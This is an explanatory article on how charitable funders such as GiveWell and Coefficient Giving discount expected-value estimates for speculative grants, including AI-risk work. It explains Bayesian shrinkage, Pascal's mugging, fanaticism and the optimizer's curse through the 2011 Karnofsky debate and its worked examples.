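# How Grantmakers Discount Expected Value Estimates for Speculative Projects

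## Expected value, cost-effectiveness estimates and speculative grants

Some charitable funders choose among grants by estimating how much good each would do. Where evidence is thin, they multiply a guess at the project's chance of success by a guess at how much good success would do. The result can be enormous, and several funders who make such estimates don't rely on them fully. Some reduce the estimate before using it, while others limit how much of a budget can depend on it. The issue comes up most with work on rare catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics or disasters involving advanced artificial intelligence, where the stakes are so large that multiplication can make almost any grant look better than saving lives today.

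Suppose a funder has $10 million and two proposals. A health charity hands out malaria nets and prevents one death for every $5,000 it spends. A research group wants to work on averting a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, and the funder guesses that the money has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the difference. The nets prevent 2,000 deaths. The research will almost certainly prevent none, but its expected value (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability) is

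0.00001 × 100,000,000 + 0.99999 × 0 = 1,000 deaths prevented.

The nets have twice the expected value of the research. If the researchers persuade the funder that the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the research's expected value rises to 10,000 deaths prevented, five times that of the nets, even though the plan and its odds of success haven't changed. The two options break even at 200 million deaths. If a more pessimistic funder puts the chance of success at 1 in 100 million, the break-even point rises to 200 billion deaths. That is far more people than are alive today, but if the funder counts future generations, it is perhaps not more than will ever live. For any probability above zero, some payoff is large enough to give the research the higher expected value.

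An explicit estimate is an expected value calculated from a written formula, even if many inputs are guesses. Cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar, measured in a stated unit such as deaths prevented or years of healthy life. In the example, the nets cost $5,000 per death prevented, and the research costs $10,000 under the first guess about the catastrophe and $1,000 under the second.

The price of the nets is realistic. *Our Top Charities*, a list by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, puts the average cost of saving a life between $3,500 and $5,500 for four programs it funded in 2022–2024, with nets at the top of that range. Many good studies of nets support the figure, but it is "known" only in a relative sense, since GiveWell's 2019 estimate for the same net charity was $3,710 to prevent the death of a young child.

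No comparable evidence supports the 1 in 100,000 figure, because nobody can run a trial in which half the worlds get the research and half do not. A grant is speculative when its value depends on inputs like this, which little or no direct evidence can determine. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large funder of such grants, gives reducing the risk of a bioterrorist catastrophe as its example of a goal so hard to measure that formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants is "less illuminating". In such cases it relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and rankings. In 2019 it made an early AI safety grant of $250,000 for a summer program, then a side project of some students, to prepare software engineers for careers in the field. Coefficient Giving's chief executive recalls in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early AI safety funding "felt highly speculative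 at the time".

Funders usually have some belief about a grant's value before they see an estimate. This belief, expressed as a probability distribution (a range of possible values, each with its likelihood), is called the prior. A funder who has watched many ambitious projects fail will have a prior with most of its weight near zero. There is a formula for combining the prior with the estimate, but choosing the prior is harder. For a charity that treats children for intestinal worms, a funder could start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and nobody has reliable figures for any of these.

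### The main funders

The best documented attempts to handle this problem come from two organizations with a shared history. One is GiveWell, which looks for programs that save or improve lives most cheaply and publishes its reasoning. According to GiveWell's *Our Story*, it began with eight friends in finance researching where to donate. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007 to work on it full time, with $300,000 they raised from former coworkers. In its 2025 reporting year, GiveWell raised $616 million and directed $427 million, and it expected its grantmaking to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026.

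Coefficient Giving's *Our History* traces the organization's origin to 2011, when GiveWell met Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures. Together they started GiveWell Labs to investigate any cause that looked unusually promising, even if it lacked the kind of evidence GiveWell normally required. The project became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and an independent organization in 2017, and it took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, which remains its largest funder.

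The two organizations now have separate governing bodies and finances (GiveWell, 2017), though much of the same fortune supports both. Reid (2026) announced on November 30, 2026, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would bring their commitments to GiveWell's recommendations to $4.5 billion over three years. The same donors therefore pay for both malaria nets and research on catastrophes that may never happen, so their advisers actually face the choice between the two grants in the example.

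### Why multiplying guesses multiplies errors

The 1 in 100,000 in the example would normally come from multiplying several larger probabilities, each of them a guess. The funder might think the catastrophe has a 1 in 10 chance of happening, that this kind of research has a 1 in 100 chance of being able to stop it, that this group has a 1 in 10 chance of making the discovery, and that the chance nobody else would have made it in time is 1 in 10. Each guess looks modest, but if each is three times too high, the product is 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times too high, and the expected number of deaths prevented falls from 1,000 to about 12.

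When an estimate multiplies several independent guesses, errors in different directions partly cancel, but the typical error still grows with the number of guesses. If each of four guesses is typically off by a factor of 3, in either direction, their product is typically off by a factor of 3 to the power √4, which is 9. With ten such guesses, the factor is about 32. The exponent is the square root of the number of guesses because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the variances of independent errors add. A sum of independent guesses of similar size, by contrast, is proportionally more accurate than the individual guesses.

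Errors also cancel only if they are independent, and people who build these chains often lean toward optimism at every step. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky reported that the further GiveWell dug into a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. For malaria nets, GiveWell (2017) recounts an estimate by the economist Jeffrey Sachs that every hundred nets save one child a year and that a net lasts five years. At $10 a net, $1,000 then saves five children, or one for every $200. GiveWell's recent average for nets is $5,500, more than 27 times as much, even though a net now costs about $6. Some of that gap may reflect real changes between the two dates. Still, this was a short chain about a well-studied product, and the chains behind speculative grants are longer and have less evidence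 to constrain them.

In 2011, Karnofsky criticized the argument that a very rough estimate can be taken at face value because it is as likely to be too low as too high. Proponents might then cut the estimate, say by 75 percent to allow for waste, and find that the grant still looked excellent. The philosopher William MacAskill, then known as Will Crouch, had argued this way for a deworming charity in 2010. About 74 percent of the charity's money went to deworming programs, and a published estimate put deworming at $3.40 per disability-adjusted life-year, roughly a year of healthy life. Even if everything else the charity spent was wasted, the cost would rise only to $4.60. The arithmetic is right, but it allows only for waste, and a cut of about a quarter would not protect against a large error in the $3.40 estimate itself.

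A ranking based on raw estimates also doesn't account for how well supported each estimate is. Karnofsky imagined someone who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, and who also makes a wild guess that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Ranking by raw estimates would favor the donation over saving the child. Few people would accept that, seemingly because the research estimate is hardly knowledge at all. He also pointed out that ranking charities this way would create a bad incentive, because a charity would do best to announce a high-value program and disclose as little as possible about its progress.

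### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone to comply by promising or threatening something unimaginably large. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named it, and in his *Pascal’s Mugging* (2007) the stranger asks for five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. Even with one arrow fewer, the number is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion layers tall. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number takes only a few symbols to write. On theories that tie a hypothesis's probability to the length of its shortest description, adding victims therefore barely lowers the probability, and the expected loss from refusing far exceeds five dollars. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI built to always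 act on such calculations, and admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

In *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the man is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still refuses, because he doubts the man has that much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he can and will deliver on any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal hands over the wallet because his expected gain is 100 happy days and he gives up only one.

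In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, Pascal is right at first to find a bigger promise less believable. This protects him only if the probability he assigns falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows. He loses his wallet because he settles on one probability for every promise, so the mugger can offer a reward large enough to outweigh it.

Unlike the mugger in the alley, a research group applying for a grant has a record one can examine, and its chances are not 1 in 10 quadrillion. But the argument for supporting it can take the same form. Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell had met numerous people who thought charities working against human extinction must be the best ones to support, because with so much at stake "any imaginable probability of success" would put them ahead. *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* gives an example closer to a grant application. Its mugger sits in a pub,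 wants a pint, and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and a minute chance that an everyday action might affect it, rather than on magic.

The underlying view, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that any sure good, however great, is worse than some gamble with a tiny chance of a large enough good. A funder may be wise to back a project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, but doing so doesn't require accepting fanaticism, which applies to every probability above zero, however small. Anyone who always prefers the higher expected value is committed to fanaticism, unless there is an upper limit on how much good an outcome can contain.

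Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, shows where maximizing expected value can lead, using a choice similar to the funder's. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and prevent one death for certain, or give it to speculative research that might, in the far future, allow infinitely many blissful lives. The research would have the higher expected value even if the chance that the donation makes the difference were 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> and the bednets saved a billion people. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but concludes that rejecting fanaticism, the view that favors the research, has worse implications. Few other philosophers have defended fanaticism.

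### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who seem to disagree about discounting are often answering different questions. One is whether a funder should try to maximize expected value at all. Another is whether a formula filled with guesses comes close to the true expected value. A third is whether the different kinds of good a funder can do share a common scale, so that they can be added up.

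The philosopher Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can, commented on Karnofsky's post that it was "not very controversial" that one should maximize expected value in this kind of decision, so long as one calculates it correctly. He read the post as a justified attack on unadjusted figures, and Karnofsky accepted that he had not been arguing against the goal of maximizing expected value. But that goal is somewhat more controversial than Ord suggested. Some philosophers would ignore sufficiently small probabilities, and many economists would cap how much any outcome can count. Both groups object to the goal itself, so better estimates would not resolve their disagreement with Ord.

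Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought Ord's distinction understated the objection. He compared explicit calculation to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice. He observed that people who achieve a great deal seldom multiply probabilities by payoffs, and instead have a feel for which effects are large. Another commenter, Jonah S., replied that the true values of charitable projects may differ by many orders of magnitude, and that unaided intuition is often insensitive to differences of that size. Karnofsky conceded that going with one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one likes, and that outsiders can at least check a formula. But he still thought that when the inputs are rough enough, using a formula loses more in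 accuracy than it gains in transparency. Comparing past estimates with what happened could help answer this question, at least for grants with measurable results.

Better forecasting would not solve the problem of units. Suppose a funder knew exactly how many hens a campaign would free from cages and how many children a net program would save. The campaign could look vastly more cost-effective if the suffering of hens matters even slightly, but it is worthless if that suffering does not matter at all. No further fact about hens or nets would settle whether it matters. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* holds that some sets of moral assumptions have "no obvious shared scale", and gives this as its main reason for dividing money among them instead of backing whichever has the highest estimate. It acknowledges that this position is controversial in philosophy and does not claim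 that it is obviously correct.

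## Adjusting an estimate with a skeptical prior

In his 2011 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky argued that donors should adjust rough estimates with a prior. He called ranking charities by unadjusted estimates "explicit expected value". One of his examples was the Back of the Envelope Guide to Philanthropy, which estimated that lobbying for more foreign aid was 8 to 22 times as good an investment as VillageReach, a health charity GiveWell recommended at the time. In Karnofsky's reading, the guide treated this comparison as decisive.

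He had several informal objections to this and trusted them more than the mathematics he then presented. Two were the drowning child example and the advantage secretive charities would gain. He also expected donors who ranked by raw estimates to give nearly everything to people they knew little about. Strangers far outnumber acquaintances, and estimates about them vary more, so the highest estimate will usually be for a stranger.

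Another objection was that taking estimates literally discourages people from checking them. Suppose a donor estimates that a $1 million grant would save 1,000 lives and that the next best use of the money would save 10. Spending $100,000 to find out whether the grant works gives up 100 expected lives. If the check proved the grant worthless, the remaining $900,000 would save only nine lives elsewhere. A commenter on Less Wrong, a forum where Karnofsky also posted the GiveWell article, replied that checking also has expected value because it can redirect money to something better. It does, but in this example the benefit is at most nine lives, so a donor who believes the estimates still shouldn't check unless many later grants depend on the result.

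The philosopher Nick Beckstead, a colleague of Ord's at Giving What We Can, had a better reply on secrecy. He argued that if everyone knew donors reasoned well, effective charities would publish their evidence to stand out, and donors would hold it against charities that didn't. He granted that real donors fall far short of reasoning this well.

### Weighing an estimate against a prior

Karnofsky thought it fairly clear that a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars should rank above a new one with three reviews averaging 5. Raw averages favor the new one. The review site Yelp doesn't appear to disclose how it handles such cases, but BeerAdvocate, which ranks beers, published its formula:

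weighted rank = v/(v + m) × R + m/(v + m) × C

R is the beer's average rating, v is its number of reviews, C is the average across all beers (3.66 at the time), and m is a constant that BeerAdvocate had set to 10. In effect, every beer starts with ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 each. A beer with a single five-star review scores 3.78, one with ten scores 4.33, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. With the same constants, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

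BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing 10 instead of 1 or 100. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a higher number, and that after it lowered the number, little-known beers with high ratings overtook mainstream ones at the top of the list.

An estimate of a charity's cost-effectiveness doesn't come with a number of reviews, so the weights have to come from somewhere else. Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei to work them out from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of new evidence. Amodei's model has a prior with mean μ and standard deviation s, and an estimate E whose error has standard deviation e. If the prior and the error both follow a normal curve, then

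corrected mean = (μ/s² + E/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

This is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The variance of the corrected belief is 1 ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²), which is smaller than the variance of either the prior or the estimate. BeerAdvocate's formula has the same structure. The average of v independent reviews has 1/v the variance of a single review, so its weight is proportional to v, and the prior has the same weight as m reviews.

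For his charts, Karnofsky used a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10. Zero stands for an average use of the money, not a worthless one. With these numbers, the formula reduces to 10/(1 + e²). If the error e is 0.5, the corrected value is 8, so the donor can take the estimate almost literally. An error of 1 gives 5, halfway between the prior and the estimate, and an error of 3 gives 1. If the error is 10, as large as the estimate, the corrected value is about 0.1, so the donor has learned almost nothing.

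Statisticians call this movement toward the prior shrinkage. Ord gave the example of an IQ test in the comments. Someone who scores 150 on one test will probably score lower on another, because the population average is 100 and its standard deviation is 15. If the test's error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the formula puts the person's true score at 145. This happens even if the test is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero for people of any given true score. True scores of 145 are more common than true scores of 155, so a result of 150 is more often an overestimate of the first than an underestimate of the second. The same effect contributes to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate in a group to be too high. Shrinkage also works in the other direction, and Ord said he would raise an estimate that fell below the average.

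Yudkowsky objected to the chart in which the prior and the estimate are equally precise. When the two barely overlap, he thought, a funder should admit confusion instead of settling on a compromise. His objection is sound, because if the prior and the error both have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 should turn up less than once in a trillion tries. The funder is far more likely to have misjudged the prior or the error, and averaging the two estimates hides that. Another commenter thought the charts were artificial examples meant only to show the adjustment. That seems right, but a funder who applied the formula mechanically could make this mistake with real grants.

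A more practical danger is counting the prior twice. The model assumes a raw estimate, but people who make estimates often tone down anything that looks too good to be true. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a 2013 reply, credits this point to the commenter Oscar Cunningham. Suppose an analyst starts with an estimate of 10, corrects it to 5, and passes on only the 5. A funder who mistakes that for a raw estimate with an error of 1 will halve it again, to 2.5. Karnofsky answered that he had examined many prominent estimates of charitable programs and had never seen a formal adjustment of this kind, though that doesn't rule out informal ones. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* explains that GiveWell later came to prefer adjusting its inputs skeptically rather than correcting the final figure.

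### When a larger claim counts for less

Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging. He kept the prior at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and supposed that someone claims an action has a value of X. The claim is so rough that the truth could easily be 0 or 2X, so he set the standard deviation of the error to X as well. Putting these numbers into the formula gives

corrected value = (X/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

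The corrected value rises with X until it reaches its maximum of 0.5 at X = 1, and then it falls. It is 0.4 for a claim of 2, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and just under 1/X for very large claims. A mugger who threatens more victims therefore becomes less persuasive. Karnofsky thought this matched common sense, since a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm an astronomical number.

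The adjusted value falls because the evidence stays weak however large the claim is, while the prior makes large true values rapidly less plausible. An estimate of X with an error of X is only about 1.65 times as likely to appear if the true value is X as if it is 0, whether X is 1 or a million. The prior's density is about 10<sup>22</sup> times lower at 10 standard deviations from the mean than at the center.

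The result therefore depends on how the error grows with X. If the error stays fixed at e, the corrected value is X/(1 + e²), which rises in proportion to X. A mugger can then overcome any fixed error by naming a large enough number, even though the prior is just as skeptical. Ord accepted that error should increase with the estimate but doubted that it increases so quickly, and suggested half of X or the square root of X instead. If the error is half of X, the corrected value peaks at 1 instead of 0.5, when X is 2, and then falls as before. If the error is the square root of X, the corrected value never falls as X grows.

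| Claim (X) | Corrected value if error is X | If error is √X | If error is fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | just under 1 | 100 |

If the prior and the estimate's error are both normally distributed, larger claims can raise the funder's adjusted estimate without limit unless the error's standard deviation grows at least as fast as the square root of the claimed value.

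Karnofsky defended the faster growth in a November 2011 follow-up, GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. When the error is set equal to the estimate, the chance that the right answer is zero or less is always 16 percent. He found this reasonable for back-of-the-envelope figures, because a more extreme result doesn't make the whole calculation any less likely to be worthless. If he had calculated that malaria nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have suspected a mistake at once. This is a sensible assumption about the errors in rough estimates, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

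It also has an odd consequence, which the commenter Ron Noble pointed out. A normal error is symmetrical, so the more good someone claims a charity will do, the more harm is possible under the model. Taken by itself, an estimate of a billion lives saved would imply a 2 percent chance that the charity causes more than a billion deaths. Karnofsky replied that every model is a simplification, and that nobody had proposed a better one that led to different broad conclusions.

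Skepticism doesn't require this symmetry. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* describes an invention that is worth 0 with probability 0.4999, 1 with probability 0.5, and 100 with probability 0.0001. Its expected value is 0.51. An analyst who gets the right answer half the time, and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, reports that it is worth 100. This report is four times as likely if the invention is worth 100 as if it isn't, but that value was so improbable initially that the expected value rises only to 0.54. The report has little effect even though the invention can't do harm. But if the best outcome were worth a million instead of 100, with the same probabilities, the expected value after the report would be about 400.

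### Why Karnofsky rejected flat discounts

People who suspected that their estimates were too optimistic sometimes multiplied them by 20, 10 or 1 percent. Karnofsky thought these figures were ad hoc. The right correction depends on how weak the estimate is, how strong the prior is and how far apart the two are, and a fixed percentage doesn't account for any of these.

He mainly objected to the argument that an estimate is probably worthless but the stakes make up for it. Someone may allow a 99.99 percent chance that the reasoning behind a claim of value X is completely wrong, which sounds very cautious. But the expected value is still at least 0.0001X, which can be as high as one likes if X is large enough. This discount is almost the same as the one in the last column of the table, where a fixed error of 100 multiplies every claim by 1/10,001. The formula therefore gives a flat discount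 if one assumes that large claims are no less reliable than small ones.

Karnofsky wrote that the proper correction is much larger than 99.99 percent, but in his model that holds only for claims above about 100 standard deviations. A flat 99.99 percent discount is too lenient for claims above that level and too severe for claims below it. For example, it reduces a claim of 10 standard deviations to 0.001, while his formula reduces it to 0.1, which is a hundred times as much.

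A flat discount may not always be a mistake. If an estimate is either exactly right or completely worthless, the expected value is the estimate multiplied by the chance that it is right. The 2013 reply applies this all-or-nothing model to work on extinction risks. It uses Anna Salamon's estimate, from a talk, that research on AI risk would save eight existing lives per dollar in expectation, or one for roughly ten cents. The comparison is with international aid, which saves a life for about $1,000. Aid would save more lives per dollar only if the chance that Salamon's estimate is right were below about 1 in 10,000, and counting future generations would favor the research further. The model suits projects that either work as planned or fail entirely. But the probability has to come from examining the particular claim, and Karnofsky's complaint was that people chose it first and then kept it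 as the stakes grew.

In a disagreement with Karnofsky, Ord cited his own paper on how to allow for the chance that an argument is wrong. Karnofsky replied that the paper used the method he was criticizing, since it supposed a 90 percent chance of a serious flaw and showed that the argument still mattered. Ord said the paper was consistent with Bayesian reasoning but didn't assume a normal or log-normal prior (one that is normal on a logarithmic scale), and that neither would be correct for Pascal's mugger. Priors that assign more probability to extreme values can lead to much smaller corrections.

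### A prior without a number

The formula requires a figure for the prior, but Karnofsky declined to give one. He thought his intuition drew on many comparison groups at once, and that writing down only the parts he could name and justify would make the prior less accurate.

David Barry, a commenter with no ties to either organization, showed how much depends on the choice of prior. He took a published estimate that treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis saves a life for about $100, and assumed that a charity at the top 5 percent mark for such work achieves this. If the middle 95 percent of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, a typical charity in the field saves a life for $260. The cost rises to $670 if they differ by a factor of 100, and to $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000. Barry thought the narrow range reflected Giving What We Can's view and the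 wide one GiveWell's, so the two groups could reasonably disagree about whether to recommend a charity based on the same estimate. He later noticed that he had not accounted for error in the $100 figure itself.

Some people claim to have almost no prior, which lets them take rough estimates nearly at face value. A wider prior does reduce the discount. If its standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks only to 5. But Karnofsky objected that nobody is so ignorant, because people have seen what their own actions accomplish, and even a vague sense of that can outweigh a very rough estimate. He also rejected a suggestion by the commenter Brian Slesinsky to start by giving each of N charities a 1 in N chance of being the best, because that would replace what a funder knows with a convenient figure.

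The size of the estimate error is just as hard to quantify. When Barry suggested that intuitions can usually be modeled, Karnofsky explained why he trusted malaria nets more than deworming. Deaths are easier to count than illness. Several randomized trials and large national campaigns had found similar benefits from nets. For deworming, he knew of only one randomized study that also tried to count the benefits to untreated people, and it covered 75 schools in one part of Kenya. Malaria also has obvious symptoms, but he couldn't confidently describe what a worm infection does to someone. All of this affects how far off an estimate might be, but he couldn't see how to turn it into a variance. Barry was more persuaded after the exchange that GiveWell's approach got better results.

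So Karnofsky used the formula as a guide to judgment and relied on rules of thumb. The more someone asked him to do, the more evidence he required. He considered whether estimates varied mostly because of real differences or because of error. He was wary of conclusions that defied common sense unless the evidence was strong, because they might lie far outside his prior. He preferred a charity with very strong evidence and a reasonably high estimate to one with weaker evidence and an extremely high estimate.

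He also gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it. If K independent estimates all equal X and each has an error of X, their combined error is X/√K. The corrected value then peaks at √K/2, when X is √K. Four estimates raise the peak from 0.5 to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5. Estimates are rarely truly independent, since they tend to share data and simplifications. In practice, GiveWell looked for places where a charity's story could turn out to be false, and Karnofsky compared this work to investigative journalism.

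### The dispute over calculation

Ord distinguished the goal of maximizing expected value from the method of calculating it, but this did not settle how much he and Karnofsky agreed in practice. Karnofsky described himself as risk-neutral in his giving. Ord said that Giving What We Can had informally moved estimates toward the average since before its launch in 2009, and by more when the evidence was weak. But Karnofsky noted that the group's charity rankings seemed to follow the published cost-effectiveness figures exactly, and that it had published nothing on how large the errors in those figures might be. Ord answered that the group quoted raw figures because it had no other calculated ones, and that people tend to dislike adjusted figures because they depend on a subjective prior.

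Amodei's objection that explicit calculation can be the wrong level of abstraction also applied to his own formula. He meant the formula to show that raw estimates mislead, and thought it was much harder to use it to correct them. He gave two examples of work whose value is hard to calculate, promoting the rule of law in a country and improving the incentives of nonprofits. Both eventually help people, but only through small changes in the behavior of millions. He also found the language of expected value "dangerously seductive" because the caveats seem to vanish once there is a number on the page.

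Jonah Sinick, commenting as Jonah S., wanted to improve the calculations instead. He worried that intuition misses differences of many orders of magnitude, which is a serious problem for Karnofsky's position. In the worked example, raising the error from 1 to 10 cuts the corrected value by a factor of 50, and a funder who corrects by intuition has to notice that difference. Sinick suggested practicing predictions and checking them, making the Bayesian correction explicit, studying what experts think and why, and rejecting results that conflict with strong intuitions. Amodei agreed about studying expert opinion but doubted most of the other suggestions. He said anyone who could reliably train themselves to estimate probabilities should be able to make a lot of money in the stock market. Sinick replied that the trading firm Jane Street was said to train its employees this way.

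Commenters offered little evidence on this question. It pointed both ways, and none of it concerned charities. Sinick passed on a summary of a study in which people rated jams, and those who had to give reasons agreed less with professional tasters than those who didn't. In 2013 Tobi Fankhänel cited work by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found that simple formulas often predict better than experts' overall judgments. Karnofsky agreed that this is sometimes true, but pointed out that such formulas differ from a complicated expected value calculation built on guesses.

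The disagreement was sharpest over global catastrophes, where Sinick thought detailed models would be most useful. Amodei thought it mattered more whether anyone could do anything about the danger yet. He argued that if people understood future biological weapons well enough to counter them, the work would be worthwhile regardless of a detailed model's results, and that until then the model would probably be wrong. He didn't expect ever to have to choose in practice between a charity that reduces such risks and one that fights poverty. Yudkowsky, who considered AI an emergency, also wanted his colleagues to stop arguing from small probabilities of large impacts. He thought the probability was large for AI, and that the world should spend at least $10 million a year on making it safe.

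Karnofsky did not intend the formula to rule out such work either. In the Less Wrong discussion of the GiveWell post, he said he was disputing only the argument that any imaginable chance of success is enough to justify it. GiveWell ranked charities that reduce catastrophic risks fairly high on its list for investigation, though below developing-world aid, and he had recently started looking into them, beginning with Yudkowsky's institute.

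## How the discount depends on the spread of true values and errors

The size of Karnofsky's correction depends on how widely true values vary and how far estimates tend to miss them. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, had already shown what happens to someone who ignores both and picks the highest estimate. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. None of the estimates is biased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, which is therefore the average disappointment for whoever picks it. The average disappointment rises to 1.54 with ten options and about 2.5 with a hundred. Builders who bid for contracts have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse, because the lowest bidder is often the one who most underestimated the cost.

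Differences in the options' true values weaken the curse. If the three true values are 1 apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73 percent of the time. If they are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92 percent. The original paper gave disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.05 for these cases, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected them after a reader pointed out an error in their simulation.

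Picking the option with the highest estimate can be a good decision, but the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that it is a mistake to believe the estimate itself. If all the options have the same prior and the same error, the correction shrinks every estimate by the same proportion and leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors also have standard deviation 1, estimates of 6, 4 and 2 become 3, 2 and 1. The order changes only if some estimates are less reliable than others or the options have different priors. If the error in the first estimate has standard deviation 3 instead of 1, the 6 shrinks to 0.6 and drops to last place.

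Even when the ranking stays the same, a funder needs the corrected figure to decide whether the best option beats something outside the list, such as malaria nets, and to calculate totals. Gelman considers someone who faces many separate choices, takes the better-looking option each time and adds up the expected payoffs. The sum will be too high, and so will a foundation's total if it adds up the estimates for all the grants it chose to make.

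If a funder's prior is too wide, correcting with it removes only part of the overestimate. Suppose a funder compares ten projects whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using estimates whose errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will average 2.18, but the project it describes will be worth only 1.09 on average. The correct prior halves the estimate, which removes the gap. If the funder thinks true values have a standard deviation of 2, the estimate shrinks only to 1.74, which is still 0.65 too high.

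### Corrections in orders of magnitude

Charities can differ in cost-effectiveness by factors of 10 or 100, so a logarithmic scale often suits them better. Karnofsky noted that his analysis could be applied to logarithms but didn't work through an example. Let 1 be the value of a typical project, and suppose the prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, or a factor of 10. Suppose also that someone claims a project is worth 10<sup>10</sup>, and that the typical error in such claims is two orders of magnitude. The formula now applies to exponents, so the claimed exponent, 10, gets a weight of 1/(1 + 2²), or one fifth, and shrinks to 2.

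The corrected value therefore has a median of 10<sup>2</sup>, or 100, but a mean of about 830. The mean is higher because the chance that the project is ten times better than the median raises the average far more than the chance that it is ten times worse lowers it. A funder who maximizes expected value has to use the mean.

This discount is severe, but larger claims still have larger corrected means. Every extra factor of 10 in the claim raises the corrected mean by a factor of about 1.6, so a claim of 10<sup>20</sup> has a corrected mean of 83,000. A mugger can still get any result he likes by naming a large enough number, though he has to multiply his claim by 100,000 to raise the corrected mean tenfold. The error has to grow with the claim to prevent this, as it did in Karnofsky's version. If a claim of 10<sup>10</sup> has an error of ten orders of magnitude, its corrected mean is only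 17, compared with 14 for the prior alone.

The result is extremely sensitive to both spreads. The table shows the corrected mean for the claim of 10<sup>10</sup>.

| Spread of true values | If the error is one order of magnitude | If the error is two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 170 | 7 |
| One order | 380,000 | 830 |
| Two orders | 830 million | 20 million |

The discount also depends on what "unbiased" means. It can mean that an estimate is as likely to be 100 times too high as 100 times too low. If the error is log-normal with a spread of two orders of magnitude, such an estimate still averages about 40,000 times the true value, because the overestimates are so much larger than the underestimates. Guy Srinivasan, a commenter on GiveWell's 2011 post, noticed that Amodei's write-up had treated the median of a log-normal error as its mean. If the estimates average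 out to the true value instead, the claim of 10<sup>10</sup> shrinks to a mean of about 7,000 rather than 830. Srinivasan tried this version in a spreadsheet and found that very uncertain measurements still rarely led to large corrected values.

### How widely charities differ

David Barry's calculation depends on the same spread. He placed his $100 charity at the top 5 percent mark, which is 1.65 standard deviations above the middle on a logarithmic scale, so the wider the spread, the worse the typical charity must be. He later realized he had ignored any error in the $100. Because the calculation only multiplies, such an error changes all of his results by the same factor. If the true cost at that mark is $1,000, they are all ten times too low.

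Another problem is that Barry called his results expectations, but they are medians. Nobody seems to have raised this in the discussion. A donor who picks a charity at random should expect the average number of lives saved per dollar, and that average hardly depends on the spread.

| Range of the middle 95 percent of charities | Cost per life at the median charity | Cost per life at the average lives saved per dollar |
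|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | $260 | $220 |
| Factor of 100 | $670 | $340 |
| Factor of 1,000 | $1,700 | $390 |
| Factor of 10,000 | $4,500 | $320 |

A wider spread makes the typical charity worse but the best ones better, and the two effects roughly cancel here. With the widest spread, the best 1 percent of charities would do about half of all the good if each received the same amount. So Barry's example doesn't show that people who assume a wide spread should expect less from a random charity. But once they have an estimate for a particular charity, the spread determines how far they should shrink that estimate.

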